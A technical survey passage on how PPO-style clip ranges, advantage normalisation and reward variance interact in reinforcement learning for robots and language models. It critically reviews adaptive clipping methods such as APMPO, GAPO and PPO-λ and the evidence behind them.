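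Language-model training can also succeed or fail depending on normalisation. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tested combinations of normalising and clipping in PPO with a learned reward model. Two converged, one that normalised and clipped only the rewards and advantages, and one that scaled the rewards and clipped the value network's loss. Adjusting the advantages and the value network together caused conflicts, so the researchers advise against mixing the two approaches. A clip range tuned under one of these schemes may not carry over to the other.

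For GRPO, the main dispute about normalisation is whether to divide advantages by each group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant, only subtracts the group's mean. Removing the division makes gradients smaller overall and gives less relative weight to prompts where nearly all responses succeed or fail. Adam cancels most of the change in gradient size but not the change in weighting. An experiment could separate the two effects by dividing every advantage by one standard deviation for the whole batch, which keeps the overall gradient size and removes the extra weight on those prompts.

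## Measurements from training runs: policy movement and reward variance

A fixed clip range doesn't keep policy updates the same size. With a range of 0.2, the policy moves different distances on different tasks and at different points in a run. In a language model, the same range lets the probabilities of common tokens shift much more than those of rare ones. Reward variance also changes during training, but most measurements track either the policy or the rewards but not both, so it is hard to tell whether one affects the other.

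### Probability ratios and KL on simulated robots

Engstrom and colleagues tracked how far PPO and TRPO moved the policy during training on Humanoid. At regular intervals, they measured the largest probability ratio in the batch and the average KL divergence between successive policies. They tested both standard PPO and a minimal version without its code-level optimizations.

With a clip range of 0.2, the largest probability ratio was consistently above 1.2 in both versions of PPO, but the average KL stayed low compared with the limit of 0.07 chosen for TRPO. Measurements on data not used for training were similar.

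The average KL can be low even when probability ratios often fall outside the clip range. Suppose the policy draws actions from a normal distribution, and an update shifts the mean by the same number of standard deviations in every state. The table shows the resulting ratios for a batch of 2,048 samples, the size Engstrom and colleagues used.

| Average KL | Ratios outside 0.8 to 1.2 | Typical largest ratio |
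|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5% | 1.4 |
| 0.02 | 31% | 1.9 |
| 0.045 | 50% | 2.6 |
| 0.07 | 59% | 3.3 |

At a KL of 0.02, which nominally corresponds to a clip range of 0.2, almost a third of the probability ratios are already outside that range.

*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* reports similar figures from real runs. With a clip range of 0.2, over 30% of ratios ended up outside the range on Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d, and the largest ratio exceeded 4 on every task. The fraction outside the range is about what the table gives for a KL of 0.02. At that KL, a ratio of 4 would be seven standard deviations from the average if every state had changed equally, so the policy must have changed much more in some states than in others. The largest KL in any state also grew during training, although the clip range was fixed.

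Part of the reason is that gradients from other samples can push a clipped ratio further out. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* proves that this happens for a small enough step whenever the gradient of the whole objective points in the direction that the clipped sample's gradient would have taken without clipping. In a check of a million samples, this condition held for 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task.

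Momentum adds to the effect. Optimisers such as Adam follow a running average of past gradients, which still includes the gradient from before the clip took effect. With the usual setting, each step keeps 90% of the previous average. So if a sample's gradient has been steady and then drops to zero, the average keeps pushing the ratio outwards by the equivalent of nine more steps in total, ignoring Adam's rescaling.

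Keeping the ratio within the clip range doesn't limit the KL divergence in a state, because a robot usually visits each state only once and PPO computes the ratio only for the action taken there. Suppose the old policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the robot took action 1. A new policy with a mean of 0.763 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gives that action almost the same probability density, so the ratio is about 1. The KL divergence from old to new is about 76.

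Clipping still limits how far the policy moves. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* reports that when the clip range was widened to 0.6 or the clip was removed, the largest ratios and KL divergences rose sharply and training failed on all the tasks tested. Engstrom and colleagues got good results without a clip, but they used much lower learning rates.

### How often clipping removes the gradient

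The clip fraction is the share of samples that lose their gradient to clipping. It can be smaller than the share of ratios out of range, because samples whose ratios have moved the wrong way keep their gradient. Colletti and Holzinger logged the clip fraction on their robot tasks and found that it was higher on harder tasks and exceeded half of the batch on Humanoid.

If the log ratios follow a normal distribution, half of them can fall outside the clip range only when the average KL is at least about 0.045, more than twice the nominal value. The same clip setting of 0.2 therefore seems to produce larger updates on Humanoid than on easier tasks, probably in large part because Humanoid has more motors.

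A high clip fraction is also a sign that PPO is using its data unevenly. Colletti and Holzinger's runs made ten passes over each batch in groups of 64 samples, for a total of 320 gradient steps. Once more than half of the samples have no gradient, the remaining steps depend only on the other samples. The clip range could be too narrow for the task, the learning rate too high or the number of passes too large, and the clip fraction alone isn't enough to tell which.

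Policy movement also changes within a run. In Engstrom and colleagues' measurements on Humanoid, standard PPO's average KL rose until about halfway through training and then fell, while the minimal version's kept rising. Both used a clip range of 0.2, so the clip range can't explain the difference. Only standard PPO lowered its learning rate during training, which probably explains the later fall, although the versions also differed in reward scaling and initialisation.

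### Rare and common tokens in language models

For a language model, the clip range permits a shift in a token's probability proportional to its old probability. The table shows the limits for a clip range of 0.2.

| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 0.00012 | 0.00002 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.792 | none | 0.198 |

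In Qi and colleagues' two examples, a rare token's probability changes by only about 0.01 at a ratio of 100, while a common token's changes by 0.19 at a ratio of 0.81.

Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to PPO's use of one sample to estimate how far a whole distribution has moved. In the second example, the common token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Suppose the other tokens all grow in proportion, from a total of 0.01 to 0.20. In 99 cases out of 100, the policy samples the common token, and the estimate of TV, half of |r − 1|, is 0.096, about half the true value of 0.19. In the remaining case, it samples another token, whose ratio is 20, and the estimate is 9.5. The estimate is correct on average, but neither value is close to 0.19.

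The probability ratios of rare tokens also leave the clip range more easily. A language model gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising one token's score by 0.2 lifts a probability of 0.01 to 0.0122, a ratio of 1.22. The same change lifts a probability of 0.9 to 0.917, a ratio of 1.02, even though the probability rises by over seven times as much.

Qi and colleagues logged this pattern while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems with GRPO, using a lower clip range of 0.2 and an upper one of 0.28. The tokens that lost their gradients typically had probabilities below 0.15. Many were at positions where the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens.

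To find out whether clipping these tokens slowed learning, they removed the clip for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing both the upper and lower limits worked best and made training substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit brought no significant gain in speed. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but performance later dropped as the model's outputs lost their variety. Since only the clip changed, this is much better evidence than the logs that clipping slowed learning, at least for one model and one dataset. The result supports treating rare tokens differently, as Qi and colleagues' DPPO does by measuring how much probability moved. The experiment doesn't test whether the limit should depend on rewards.

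### Policy change before the first gradient step

PPO's first gradient step should start with every ratio at 1, but in language-model training it often doesn't. Developers usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two programs can give the same token different probabilities even with identical parameters.

Qi and colleagues measured the difference between the two programs' probabilities for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The probability ratio was highly volatile for rare tokens, while the TV distance was much more stable. Some rare tokens may therefore be outside the clip range before training has changed the policy.

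Li and colleagues list three causes in their paper on masking. The first is rounding. Adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different results, and the two programs also store numbers at different precisions. The second affects mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model selects, which changes the token's probability. The third is delay. Some systems keep generating text with old parameters while training continues.

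As an example of the second cause, Li and colleagues give a token with a probability of 0.9 in the generating program and 0.001 in the training program. They put its ratio at about 900, but under their own definition it is about 0.001, so the token would have almost no weight. A ratio of 900 requires the reverse, a probability of 0.001 in the generating program and 0.9 in the training program. Such a token appears only once in a thousand draws, but if its response has a negative advantage, PPO keeps the gradient at 900 times the usual weight.

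Li and colleagues also tracked the mismatch while training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, comparing each response's average log probability per token in the two programs. A gap of 0.01 is small for one token, but it makes a 1,000-token response about 22,000 times more likely under one program than under the other. Clipping individual tokens led to a larger gap and a lower test score than weighting tokens by their ratios without clipping.

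Despite that result, training without a limit can be unstable. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so a stable algorithm should eventually have reached 100% accuracy on them. Without a limit, the mismatch grew until performance collapsed, even at the very low learning rates usual for language models.

Many systems recompute the old probabilities with the training program before the first step. Every ratio then starts at 1, so clipping doesn't account for the mismatch with the policy that generated the data. In Qi and colleagues' tests, an algorithm that clipped with recomputed probabilities also collapsed. A stable version of DPPO collapsed too when they switched it to recomputed probabilities and changed nothing else. A clip range therefore limits the distance from the policy that generated the data only if the ratios use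 that policy's own probabilities.

### How reward variance changes with the success rate

When rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy succeeds with probability p, the reward variance is p(1 − p). As the policy improves on a problem, the variance rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. The table shows three stages, with advantages standardised using the true success rate.

| Success rate | Variance | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Groups of eight with identical rewards |
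|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.3 | +3 | −0.33 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 | +0.33 | −3 | 43% |

Reward variance is the same at success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, but the updates are very different. At 0.1, the advantages largest in magnitude belong to rare successes, and the update mostly makes their tokens more likely, whereas at 0.9 they belong to rare failures, and the update mostly makes those tokens less likely. A rule that set the clip range from the variance alone would give both stages the same range.

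The reward variance of a whole batch can be even less informative. If every prompt has a success rate of 0.5, the batch variance is 0.25, all of it from differences between responses to the same prompt. The variance is also 0.25 if the policy always solves half of the prompts and never solves the rest, but then all responses to the same prompt get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing. If the success rate is 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.1 on the others, the variance is still 0.25, with 0.09 from differences within prompts and 0.16 from differences between them.

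The share of groups with no reward variance also depends on this mix. With eight responses per prompt, it is 0.8% if every prompt has a success rate of 0.5, but 22% if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even though the average is 0.5 in both cases. As a model masters its easier prompts, more of its groups will therefore provide no learning signal.

DAPO discards these groups and samples others. Huang and colleagues note that this uses data less efficiently. With groups of eight and a success rate of 0.9 on every prompt, DAPO would need about 1.75 times as many responses to fill a batch. The filter also narrows the range of reward variance across the groups used for training. In a group of eight with at least one success and one failure, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so a clip range proportional to it would vary by a factor of at most about 1.5.

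Huang and colleagues argue for an adaptive clip range, starting from rewards logged during training on a mathematics dataset. They observe that the raw rewards fluctuate strongly from batch to batch, and infer that a fixed range is too narrow for batches with stable rewards and too wide for the rest.

Some of this fluctuation would occur even if the policy never changed. Suppose each batch has 32 prompts, drawn at random from a dataset in which the policy always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest. The average reward then has a standard deviation of 0.09 across batches, and two successive batches typically differ by about 0.12, only because they contain different prompts. Supporting the inference would require logged evidence that the spread of rewards within prompts changes and that the best clip range changes with it.

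In the same experiments, the GRPO policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, also collapsed. Less varied responses tend to get more similar rewards, so earlier updates can cause a fall in reward variance, which can in turn be a reason to change later updates.

### Heavy-tailed gradients

A standard deviation doesn't show how common extreme values are, and those can be the samples that matter most. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution with the same spread. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) found in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* that PPO's gradients are heavy-tailed, especially those of the policy network. The tails grew heavier as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. The heavy tails came mainly from the probability ratios and the advantages.

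PPO multiplies the probability ratio by the advantage, so one sample can affect the gradient almost as much as the rest of the batch combined. Suppose a batch has 2,048 samples whose advantages have a standard deviation of 1, and one sample has an advantage of −10 and a ratio of 4. Its weight in the gradient is 40. If the other samples have ratios near 1 and their gradients point in unrelated directions, their combined weight is about 45.

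Garg and colleagues conclude that PPO's clipping techniques serve mainly to offset these heavy tails. On this view, clipping is less like a trust region than like outlier removal in statistics. But it removes only some outliers. PPO would remove the gradient of the sample above if its advantage were +10, but keeps it at full weight when the advantage is −10.

Qi and colleagues tested truncated importance sampling, which caps large ratios to reduce the variance of the gradient. Their runs collapsed earlier with the cap than without it. They suggest that the cap biases the update because it mostly reduces the weight of rare tokens, whose ratios vary most.

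Heavy-tailed advantages link rewards to policy movement more directly than reward variance does. Extreme advantage values make the gradient less reliable, and it becomes even less reliable as the policy moves during repeated passes over the batch. This is a reason to stop the passes earlier or tighten the limit on policy movement when advantages have heavy tails.

The argument applies less to language models with 0/1 rewards. In a group of G responses, a standardised advantage can't exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for eight responses and 3.87 for sixteen. Any heavier tails must come mainly from the ratios. On robot tasks, the advantages have no such cap and include the errors of the network that estimates state values.

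### Reward variance and damaging updates

Of these studies, the one by Qi and colleagues comes closest to tracking rewards and harmful updates together. They started with an algorithm that does not limit policy change and looked for the smallest restriction that would keep it from collapsing. They called an update bad if the response had a negative advantage and the token's probability had already fallen by more than 0.5 since the model generated the response.

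At most 0.5% of updates were bad, and removing only their gradients kept training stable. Neither raising the threshold to 0.8 nor measuring the fall from recomputed probabilities prevented a collapse. The reward curve became more erratic as the share of bad updates rose.

The intervention is good evidence that large cuts to a token's probability destabilise training, but it doesn't show that the ordinary clip allows such cuts. A token that loses at least 0.5 of probability has a ratio of at most 0.5, so a clip range of 0.2 would remove its gradient too, provided the ratio used the original probabilities. The clip does allow the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, but that fall is too small to count as bad under this definition.

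The correlation also concerns erratic reward curves, in which the average reward jumps between steps, and that is what unstable training looks like. An adaptive clip range would instead respond to the spread of rewards within a batch before the update. If high variance within a batch caused damage, batches with a wide spread would lead to more bad updates, but Qi and colleagues don't report that comparison.

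The bad updates suggest that the sign of the advantage matters. At a success rate of 0.9, standardised advantages for wrong answers average −3, compared with −0.33 at a success rate of 0.1. If strongly penalised tokens cause most of the damage, the late stage could be riskier than the early one even though the reward variance is equal. Qi and colleagues didn't divide by the standard deviation in their experiments, so they didn't test this possibility.

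Trends over a training run are poor evidence of cause because many things change at once. For example, PPO's KL on Humanoid peaked halfway through training, and the variance of a 0/1 reward also peaks partway through a run, when the success rate is one half. This similarity is poor evidence that reward variance drives policy movement, because Humanoid's rewards aren't 0 or 1 and the minimal version of PPO showed no such KL peak on the same task.

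A direct test would be to choose the clip range at random for each batch, record the spread of the advantages, and measure the policy's success rate on fresh samples before and after the update. Comparing wide and narrow ranges at each level of spread would show whether the best range depends on the spread. For a single update near a success rate of 50%, estimating the change with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 20,000 responses from each policy, whereas a batch of 32 prompts with 16 responses each has 512. The comparison could instead be averaged over many updates, with far fewer responses for each, because choosing the range at random keeps other changes during training from biasing the result.

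## Trials of clip ranges set from reward statistics

Researchers have usually written a rule that sets the clip range from the rewards and compared whole training runs with and without it, rather than choosing ranges at random. Of the two language-model rules discussed earlier, APMPO's widens the upper clip range as correct answers become more common, while GAPO's narrows it. Both methods beat their baselines. GAPO's trial on one model had fairly good controls, but APMPO's trials can't separate the benefit of adapting the range from the benefit of a wider one.

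### The two rules side by side

Huang and colleagues call APMPO's clipping rule feedback-adaptive clipping (FAC). With their settings it is

upper range = 0.2 + 0.2 × tanh(mean reward / standard deviation of rewards),

and the lower range stays at 0.2. GAPO has one version that clips tokens and another that clips whole responses. With the settings Jia and colleagues used, the token version is

upper range = 0.2 + 0.08 × (8 − c)/7,

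where c is the number of correct responses in a group of eight. Its lower range is also 0.2. The table applies both rules to a single group.

| Correct responses out of 8 | Mean / standard deviation | Upper range, FAC | Upper range, GAPO (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 2.65 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

FAC and GAPO give a lone correct response almost the same clip range, which is wider than GRPO's usual 0.2. They differ on problems that the policy usually solves. With seven correct responses, FAC lets the probabilities of their tokens rise by 40% before the gradient becomes zero, about twice the rise that GAPO allows.

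With rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate of p, the mean divided by the standard deviation is p / √(p(1 − p)) = √(p/(1 − p)), so the success rate alone determines the range, and FAC does not respond separately to variance. If the policy fails 98% of the time, the rewards are very stable, but FAC sets the range to 0.23, close to its minimum.

The APMPO paper describes FAC in two ways. The version in the text uses the mean and standard deviation over the whole batch, so every prompt in the batch gets the same range. The version in the pseudocode uses those over the responses to one prompt. Only the pseudocode version conflicts directly with GAPO. The batch version could be combined with GAPO. FAC would set the maximum range for the batch, and GAPO would set how much of it each prompt gets.

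The batch version would hardly adapt from one batch to the next. Huang and colleagues trained on batches of 512 problems, so the choice of problems typically changes the batch's success rate by about two percentage points at most. A rise from 50% to 52% increases the upper range from 0.352 to 0.356. Over a full run, the range would change slowly as the model improved. The scores of the three models they trained on mathematics rose from 62–74% to 68–82% on MATH500, which draws its problems from the same source as the training data. If their success rates during training were similar, the range stayed between 0.37 and 0.39.

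The pseudocode also leaves out the tanh, so a group with seven correct responses gets an upper range of 0.73, above the intended maximum of 0.4. More importantly, it takes only one gradient step after each round of sampling. Every probability ratio is then 1, so clipping has no effect, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes for GRPO. The other half of APMPO, a different way of averaging over tokens, has no effect either when all ratios are 1, so the printed algorithm has the same gradient as GRPO. If the reported gains are real, the actual runs probably took several steps per batch.

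### What APMPO's trials compare

Huang and colleagues trained three small language models for 400 steps and tested each on six mathematics benchmarks. APMPO adds FAC and replaces GRPO's plain average over a response's tokens with a power mean, a change called power-mean policy optimisation (PMPO). The power mean reduces the influence of tokens with unusually large ratios, and this effect strengthens as the success rate rises. The table gives the average scores for APMPO, its parts and two baselines.

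| Method | Upper clip range | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.2 | 37.1 | 29.4 | 39.9 |
| GRPO with FAC | 0.2 to 0.4 | 39.0 | 30.8 | 41.6 |
| DAPO | 0.28 | 39.6 | 31.5 | 42.8 |
| PMPO alone | 0.2 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 43.7 |
| PMPO with FAC, lower maximum | 0.2 to 0.3 | 39.8 | 30.8 | 44.6 |
| PMPO with FAC (APMPO) | 0.2 to 0.4 | 41.7 | 32.4 | 46.0 |
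| PMPO, range from the mean only | 0.2 to 0.35 | 41.1 | 31.7 | 44.3 |
| PMPO, range from the standard deviation only | 0.39 to 0.4 | 40.3 | 31.0 | 43.5 |

Adding FAC to GRPO raised the average by 1.4 to 1.9 points. (The paper's ablation lists GRPO's average on the first model as 37.5, which would make the gain there 1.5, but the six scores beside it average 37.1, as in the main results.) All these averages are still below DAPO's. DAPO differs from GRPO in more than its clip range, so its lead doesn't show that a fixed 0.28 is better than FAC's range. But FAC on its own hasn't beaten the obvious alternative of a somewhat wider fixed range.

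The gains also amount to few additional solved problems. AIME24 and AIME25 have 30 problems each and AMC23 has 40, and each benchmark counts for a sixth of the average. On the first model, three more solved problems, one from AIME24 and two from AMC23, account for three quarters of FAC's gain.

Huang and colleagues report their main results as means over three seeds, but some of the figures can't be exact means. GRPO's AMC23 score on the first model is 52.5%, or 21 problems out of 40, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Three runs have that standard deviation when two solve the same number of problems and the third differs by one, but their mean would then not be a whole number of problems. The small standard deviations are therefore a poor guide to how much a repeated experiment would vary.

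The variant that uses only the standard deviation is the closest to a control for width. It replaces the mean divided by the standard deviation with 1 divided by the standard deviation. For rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the score is at least 2 and the upper range is always between 0.393 and 0.4. In practice, this variant tests a constant upper range of about 0.4. Huang and colleagues attribute its weaker results to its favouring batches with little variation, including those in which the model consistently fails, but the upper range for those batches is at most 0.007 wider than for any other.

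The variant with a fixed clip range of 0.4 scored 1.4 to 2.5 points below APMPO. The interpretation depends on whether FAC used group or batch statistics in these runs. If it used group statistics, the comparison suggests that a range of 0.4 is too wide for problems the policy rarely solves, and that narrowing it for those problems helps. If it used batch statistics, its range was probably also close to 0.4, and the difference in scores could be due to chance.

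FAC's scores also suggest chance variation. With a maximum of 0.3, FAC's range lies between the fixed 0.2 and APMPO's range in every group, so its score would normally lie between theirs, but on the first two models it was at least a point below both. On all three models, the constant range of about 0.4 also scored slightly lower than PMPO alone, which presumably kept GRPO's 0.2.

Huang and colleagues also varied FAC's minimum and maximum. On every model, raising the maximum from 0.3 to 0.4 added 1.4 to 1.9 points, and raising the minimum from 0.1 to 0.2 added 0.6 to 1.1. These results favour wider ranges, but they don't show that adapting the range helped, because the trials had no control with a fixed upper range between 0.3 and 0.4 and everything else unchanged.

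Another test set the lower range by the same rule as the upper one, and average scores fell by 0.6 to 1.6 points. The paper's two reasons for keeping the lower range fixed are that tightening it in unstable batches would stop the model from unlearning its mistakes, and that cutting tokens' probabilities too far in one update is harmful. FAC's minimum of 0.2 equals the fixed lower range, so the rule could only have widened it, and the test supports only the second reason.

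### How rare successes move under a fixed range

Jia and colleagues based GAPO on measurements from training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 39,000 mathematics problems. They sorted the correct responses by how many other responses in the same group were also correct. Those from groups with few successes had moved further from the old policy, and the gap persisted or grew as training went on.

Much of this follows from how the advantages are calculated. In GAPO, if only one response in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 0.875. If seven are correct, each has an advantage of 0.125. The positive advantages total 0.875 in both groups, but in the first group one response receives all of it.

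With a fixed clip range, the share of tokens that lost their gradient was about the same for rare and common successes. Jia and colleagues regard this as a fault, because the model learns more from rare successes. GAPO clipped common successes more often and rare ones less often. This confirms that the rule worked as designed, but it isn't evidence that the change improves learning, because any rule that narrows the range for common successes would clip more of them.

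Jia and colleagues also tracked the correlation between the probability ratios and the advantages. In the exponential-weight solution behind their rule, the ratio should increase with the advantage. The correlation was mostly noise for the first 400 steps, then rose under every method between steps 400 and 600, when there was little clipping. After that, it fell with fixed clip ranges and eventually tended towards negative values, while with GAPO it stayed above 0.8 late in training.

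Some of this difference is also built into the method, because GAPO lets ratios go higher where advantages are larger. The fall in correlation under fixed ranges is more informative, because it shows that a uniform limit can stop the policy from moving most on the responses with the largest advantages, as it otherwise would. But a correlation doesn't measure how much more the policy moves on those responses. It could be close to 1 even if the policy moved only slightly more on rare successes than on common ones.

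### GAPO against fixed ranges

GAPO's main version clips whole responses, as GSPO does, with an upper range between 0.003 and 0.005 in these runs. Training took four gradient steps per batch, so clipping could affect all but the first. The baselines used GSPO with the upper range fixed at 0.003 or 0.005. The table shows the percentage of correct attempts, with 256 attempts per problem, averaged over three training seeds.

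| Benchmark | Fixed 0.003 | Fixed 0.005 | GAPO | GAPO minus fixed 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 15.3 | 16.2 | 18.0 | +1.7 |
| AIME25 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 10.6 | +1.0 |
| AMC | 53.1 | 55.2 | 53.4 | −1.9 |
| MATH500 | 75.2 | 75.3 | 76.6 | +1.3 |
| Minerva | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.7 | +0.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 37.3 | 37.6 | 38.0 | +0.5 |

The first four differences in the last column are statistically significant, including the lower score on AMC. On average, GAPO scored about half a point more than the fixed range of 0.005. Per attempt, it solved half a problem more out of 30 on AIME24 and about three quarters of a problem fewer out of 40 on AMC.

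Jia and colleagues expected this trade-off because GAPO moves the update towards problems that the model rarely solves, so it should help most on hard benchmarks and least on easier ones. MATH500 doesn't fit this pattern, since it is the easiest of the six benchmarks for this model and its score rose. Jia and colleagues also monitored AIME24 during training and used it to compare clip ranges, so the smaller but still significant gain on AIME25 is better evidence that GAPO helps on other hard problems.

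The controls for width are much better than in the APMPO trials. Jia and colleagues tried four fixed upper ranges on AIME24:

| Upper range | Fixed | GAPO, with this as its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 15.3 | – |
| 0.005 | 16.2 | 18.0 |
| 0.00525 | 16.0 | 18.2 |
| 0.007 | 15.9 | 17.4 |

GAPO's clip range averages about 0.004, which isn't among the fixed settings tested. To match GAPO, a fixed range of 0.004 would have to score almost two points more than 0.005 and almost three more than 0.003. That is unlikely, because the fixed settings tested differ by less than a point. The average width of the clip range alone therefore probably doesn't explain GAPO's gain on AIME24.

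Another baseline, F-GSPO, kept the clip range fixed at 0.005 and shrank the advantages for problems the model often solves. This also shifts the update towards rare successes, but F-GSPO scored 15.4 on AIME24, below ordinary GSPO with the same range. On this model, giving rare successes a wider clip range worked better than giving them relatively more weight in the gradient.

The most direct evidence that clipping matters comes from an experiment in which Jia and colleagues switched to GAPO partway through training. They took the model trained with a fixed range of 0.005 at step 600, when clipping was becoming frequent, and continued one branch with the fixed range and the other with GAPO. The correlation between ratios and advantages and the share of AIME24 problems solved at least once in 256 attempts both held up with GAPO but declined with the fixed range. Both branches started from the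 same checkpoint, so earlier differences can't explain the result.

The switch also narrowed the average upper range, from 0.005 to about 0.004. The narrower range probably doesn't explain the improvement, because in the full runs the narrowest fixed range, 0.003, led to the largest decline in the number of problems solved at least once. Late in those runs, the model solved 10.9 AIME24 problems in more than 5% of attempts with GAPO, 8.5 with a fixed range of 0.005 and 6.7 with 0.003. A fixed range seems to make the model gradually lose the ability to solve problems that it could sometimes solve before, and GAPO slows this loss.

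A more direct test of the adjustment's direction would keep the same set of ranges but reverse the rule, giving the widest to common successes as FAC's group version does. Assigning the ranges to groups at random would show whether varying them helps at all. The reported trials include neither experiment, so they don't compare FAC's direction with GAPO's under the same conditions.

The evidence from GAPO's token version (in the first table) is weaker. Dr. GRPO with a fixed clip range of 0.28, the same as the token version's maximum, scored 1.5 points lower on AIME24 and 9.9 points lower on Minerva. The clip range probably accounts for only a small part of the Minerva gap, because Dr. GRPO also weights tokens differently from GAPO, and it scored 22.4 on Minerva when every other method scored between 30 and 33. The token version scored 0.7 points higher on average than GRPO with a fixed range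 of 0.2.

Jia and colleagues also tried GAPO on two other models, with one training run per setting. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its average was 24.1, compared with 23.0 for a fixed range of 0.005, and the difference on AIME24 was only 0.2 points. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, GAPO beat GSPO on all six benchmarks, by 2.7 points on AIME24. Instead of the earlier loss on AMC, scores there rose by about four points on both models. With single runs, it is unclear whether the trade-off depends on the model or the AMC results vary a lot between seeds. GAPO also scored higher in a coding trial on the distilled model, by 2.4 points on one benchmark and 3.5 on another, again with one run each.

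The number of responses per problem limits how finely the rule can distinguish problems. A group of four has three levels between complete failure and complete success, and a group of eight has seven. Increasing the group size from four to eight widened GAPO's lead over a fixed range on AIME24. With larger groups, training was more stable but scores did not noticeably improve further.

### Ranges set from advantages, entropy or returns

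Researchers working on games and simulated robots had tried related ideas earlier. PPO-λ, the 2018 method of Chen and colleagues, keeps PPO's clip but adds a target ratio for each action, taken from the exponential-weight solution. In effect, it replaces an action's advantage A in the gradient with

A − λ × log r,

which falls to zero when the ratio reaches exp(A/λ). With λ = 1, an action with an advantage of 0.1 stops moving at a ratio of 1.105, well inside a clip range of 0.2. An action with an advantage of 1 would stop only at 2.7, so the clip stops it first. The permitted change therefore grows with the advantage until it reaches the clip range.

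PPO-λ standardises the advantages in each batch and starts with λ at 1. If the advantages follow a normal distribution, only about one in seven positive advantages gives a target ratio below 1.2, so the clip still sets the limit for most actions. The clip range shrinks steadily to zero during training, and λ rises to match, reaching 1.9 when the range has halved from 0.2 to 0.1. This keeps the share of actions with targets inside the range roughly constant, so PPO-λ adapts to an action's advantage relative to others in the batch, not to how much rewards vary overall.

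Chen and colleagues compared PPO-λ with PPO on six Atari games and four simulated-robot tasks, using the same settings apart from λ. They judged PPO-λ clearly better on five games and two robot tasks. The largest difference was on the walking task Walker2D, where PPO-λ's final score was 2,312 and PPO's was 946. On Hopper, the scores were 1,762 and 1,747. The results tables give neither the number of seeds nor a measure of spread, which matters on tasks where scores vary widely between runs. Changing λ between 0.1 and 5 made no significant difference. This is surprising if the target causes the improvement, because most targets fall inside the clip range at λ = 5 and almost none do at λ = 0.1.

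In Dual-Adaptive Z-Score PPO, Mahmoud and Kaabouch set each sample's clip range from the size of its advantage relative to the rest of the batch and the probability of the chosen action. Large advantages and likely actions get wider ranges. But the range varies only between 0.195 and 0.205, around PPO's fixed 0.2. The table shows the final returns over three seeds.

| Task | PPO, fixed 0.2 | Dual-Adaptive Z-Score PPO |
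|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 20 ± 73 | 123 ± 26 |
| CartPole | 388 ± 122 | 185 ± 17 |
| Acrobot | −91 ± 5 | −84 ± 12 |

A 2.5% change in the clip range seems unlikely to add 100 points on one task and remove 200 on another. Relative to the spread between seeds, the loss on CartPole is somewhat stronger evidence than the gain on LunarLander, but both are more likely to reflect chance. Every method used the same architecture, optimiser and training schedule, but the difference between the methods was too small and the seeds too few to show whether the clip range affected the scores. Mahmoud and Kaabouch present the findings as preliminary. They also tested a version that sets the range from the size of the advantage alone, which scored 43 on LunarLander, 320 on CartPole and −77 on Acrobot. Adding the action's probability therefore went with a better result on LunarLander and worse results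 on the other two tasks, though these differences could also be chance. They did not test a version that used the action's probability alone.

*PPO-BR* (2025) proposes a range that widens while the policy's entropy is high and narrows once rewards stop improving. Entropy is usually high early in training and rewards usually level off late, so both signals tend to shrink the range over time. FAC's batch version instead widens the range over a run as the success rate rises. The relevant control for PPO-BR is a range that shrinks at the same average rate without using either signal. The paper also says that the method keeps the range between set limits and retains monotonic improvement. The limits alone don't guarantee monotonic improvement, because the improvement bound permits only far smaller changes than ordinary clip ranges allow.

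In all of these methods, the designer decides in advance which statistic should widen the range. *Adaptive Proximal Policy Optimization with Upper Confidence Bound* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead selects the range during training by testing a list of candidates. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the results. Before each update, the algorithm adds a bonus to each range's estimated return, with larger bonuses for ranges it has seldom tried, and picks the range with the highest total. After the update, it runs the new policy for several episodes and uses the average return to revise the estimate for that range.

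The return after an update is a poor measure of the clip range used for it, because the return depends mostly on earlier updates. Suppose the policy improves from a return of 100 to 200 whichever ranges the algorithm picks. The ranges used late in training will then look better than those used early. Scoring each range by the change in return would avoid this, but the change from one update is small and takes many episodes to measure. The formula for the estimate also appears to contain a sign error. It subtracts the return obtained with a range from the average return, so a range that did better than average would get a lower score.

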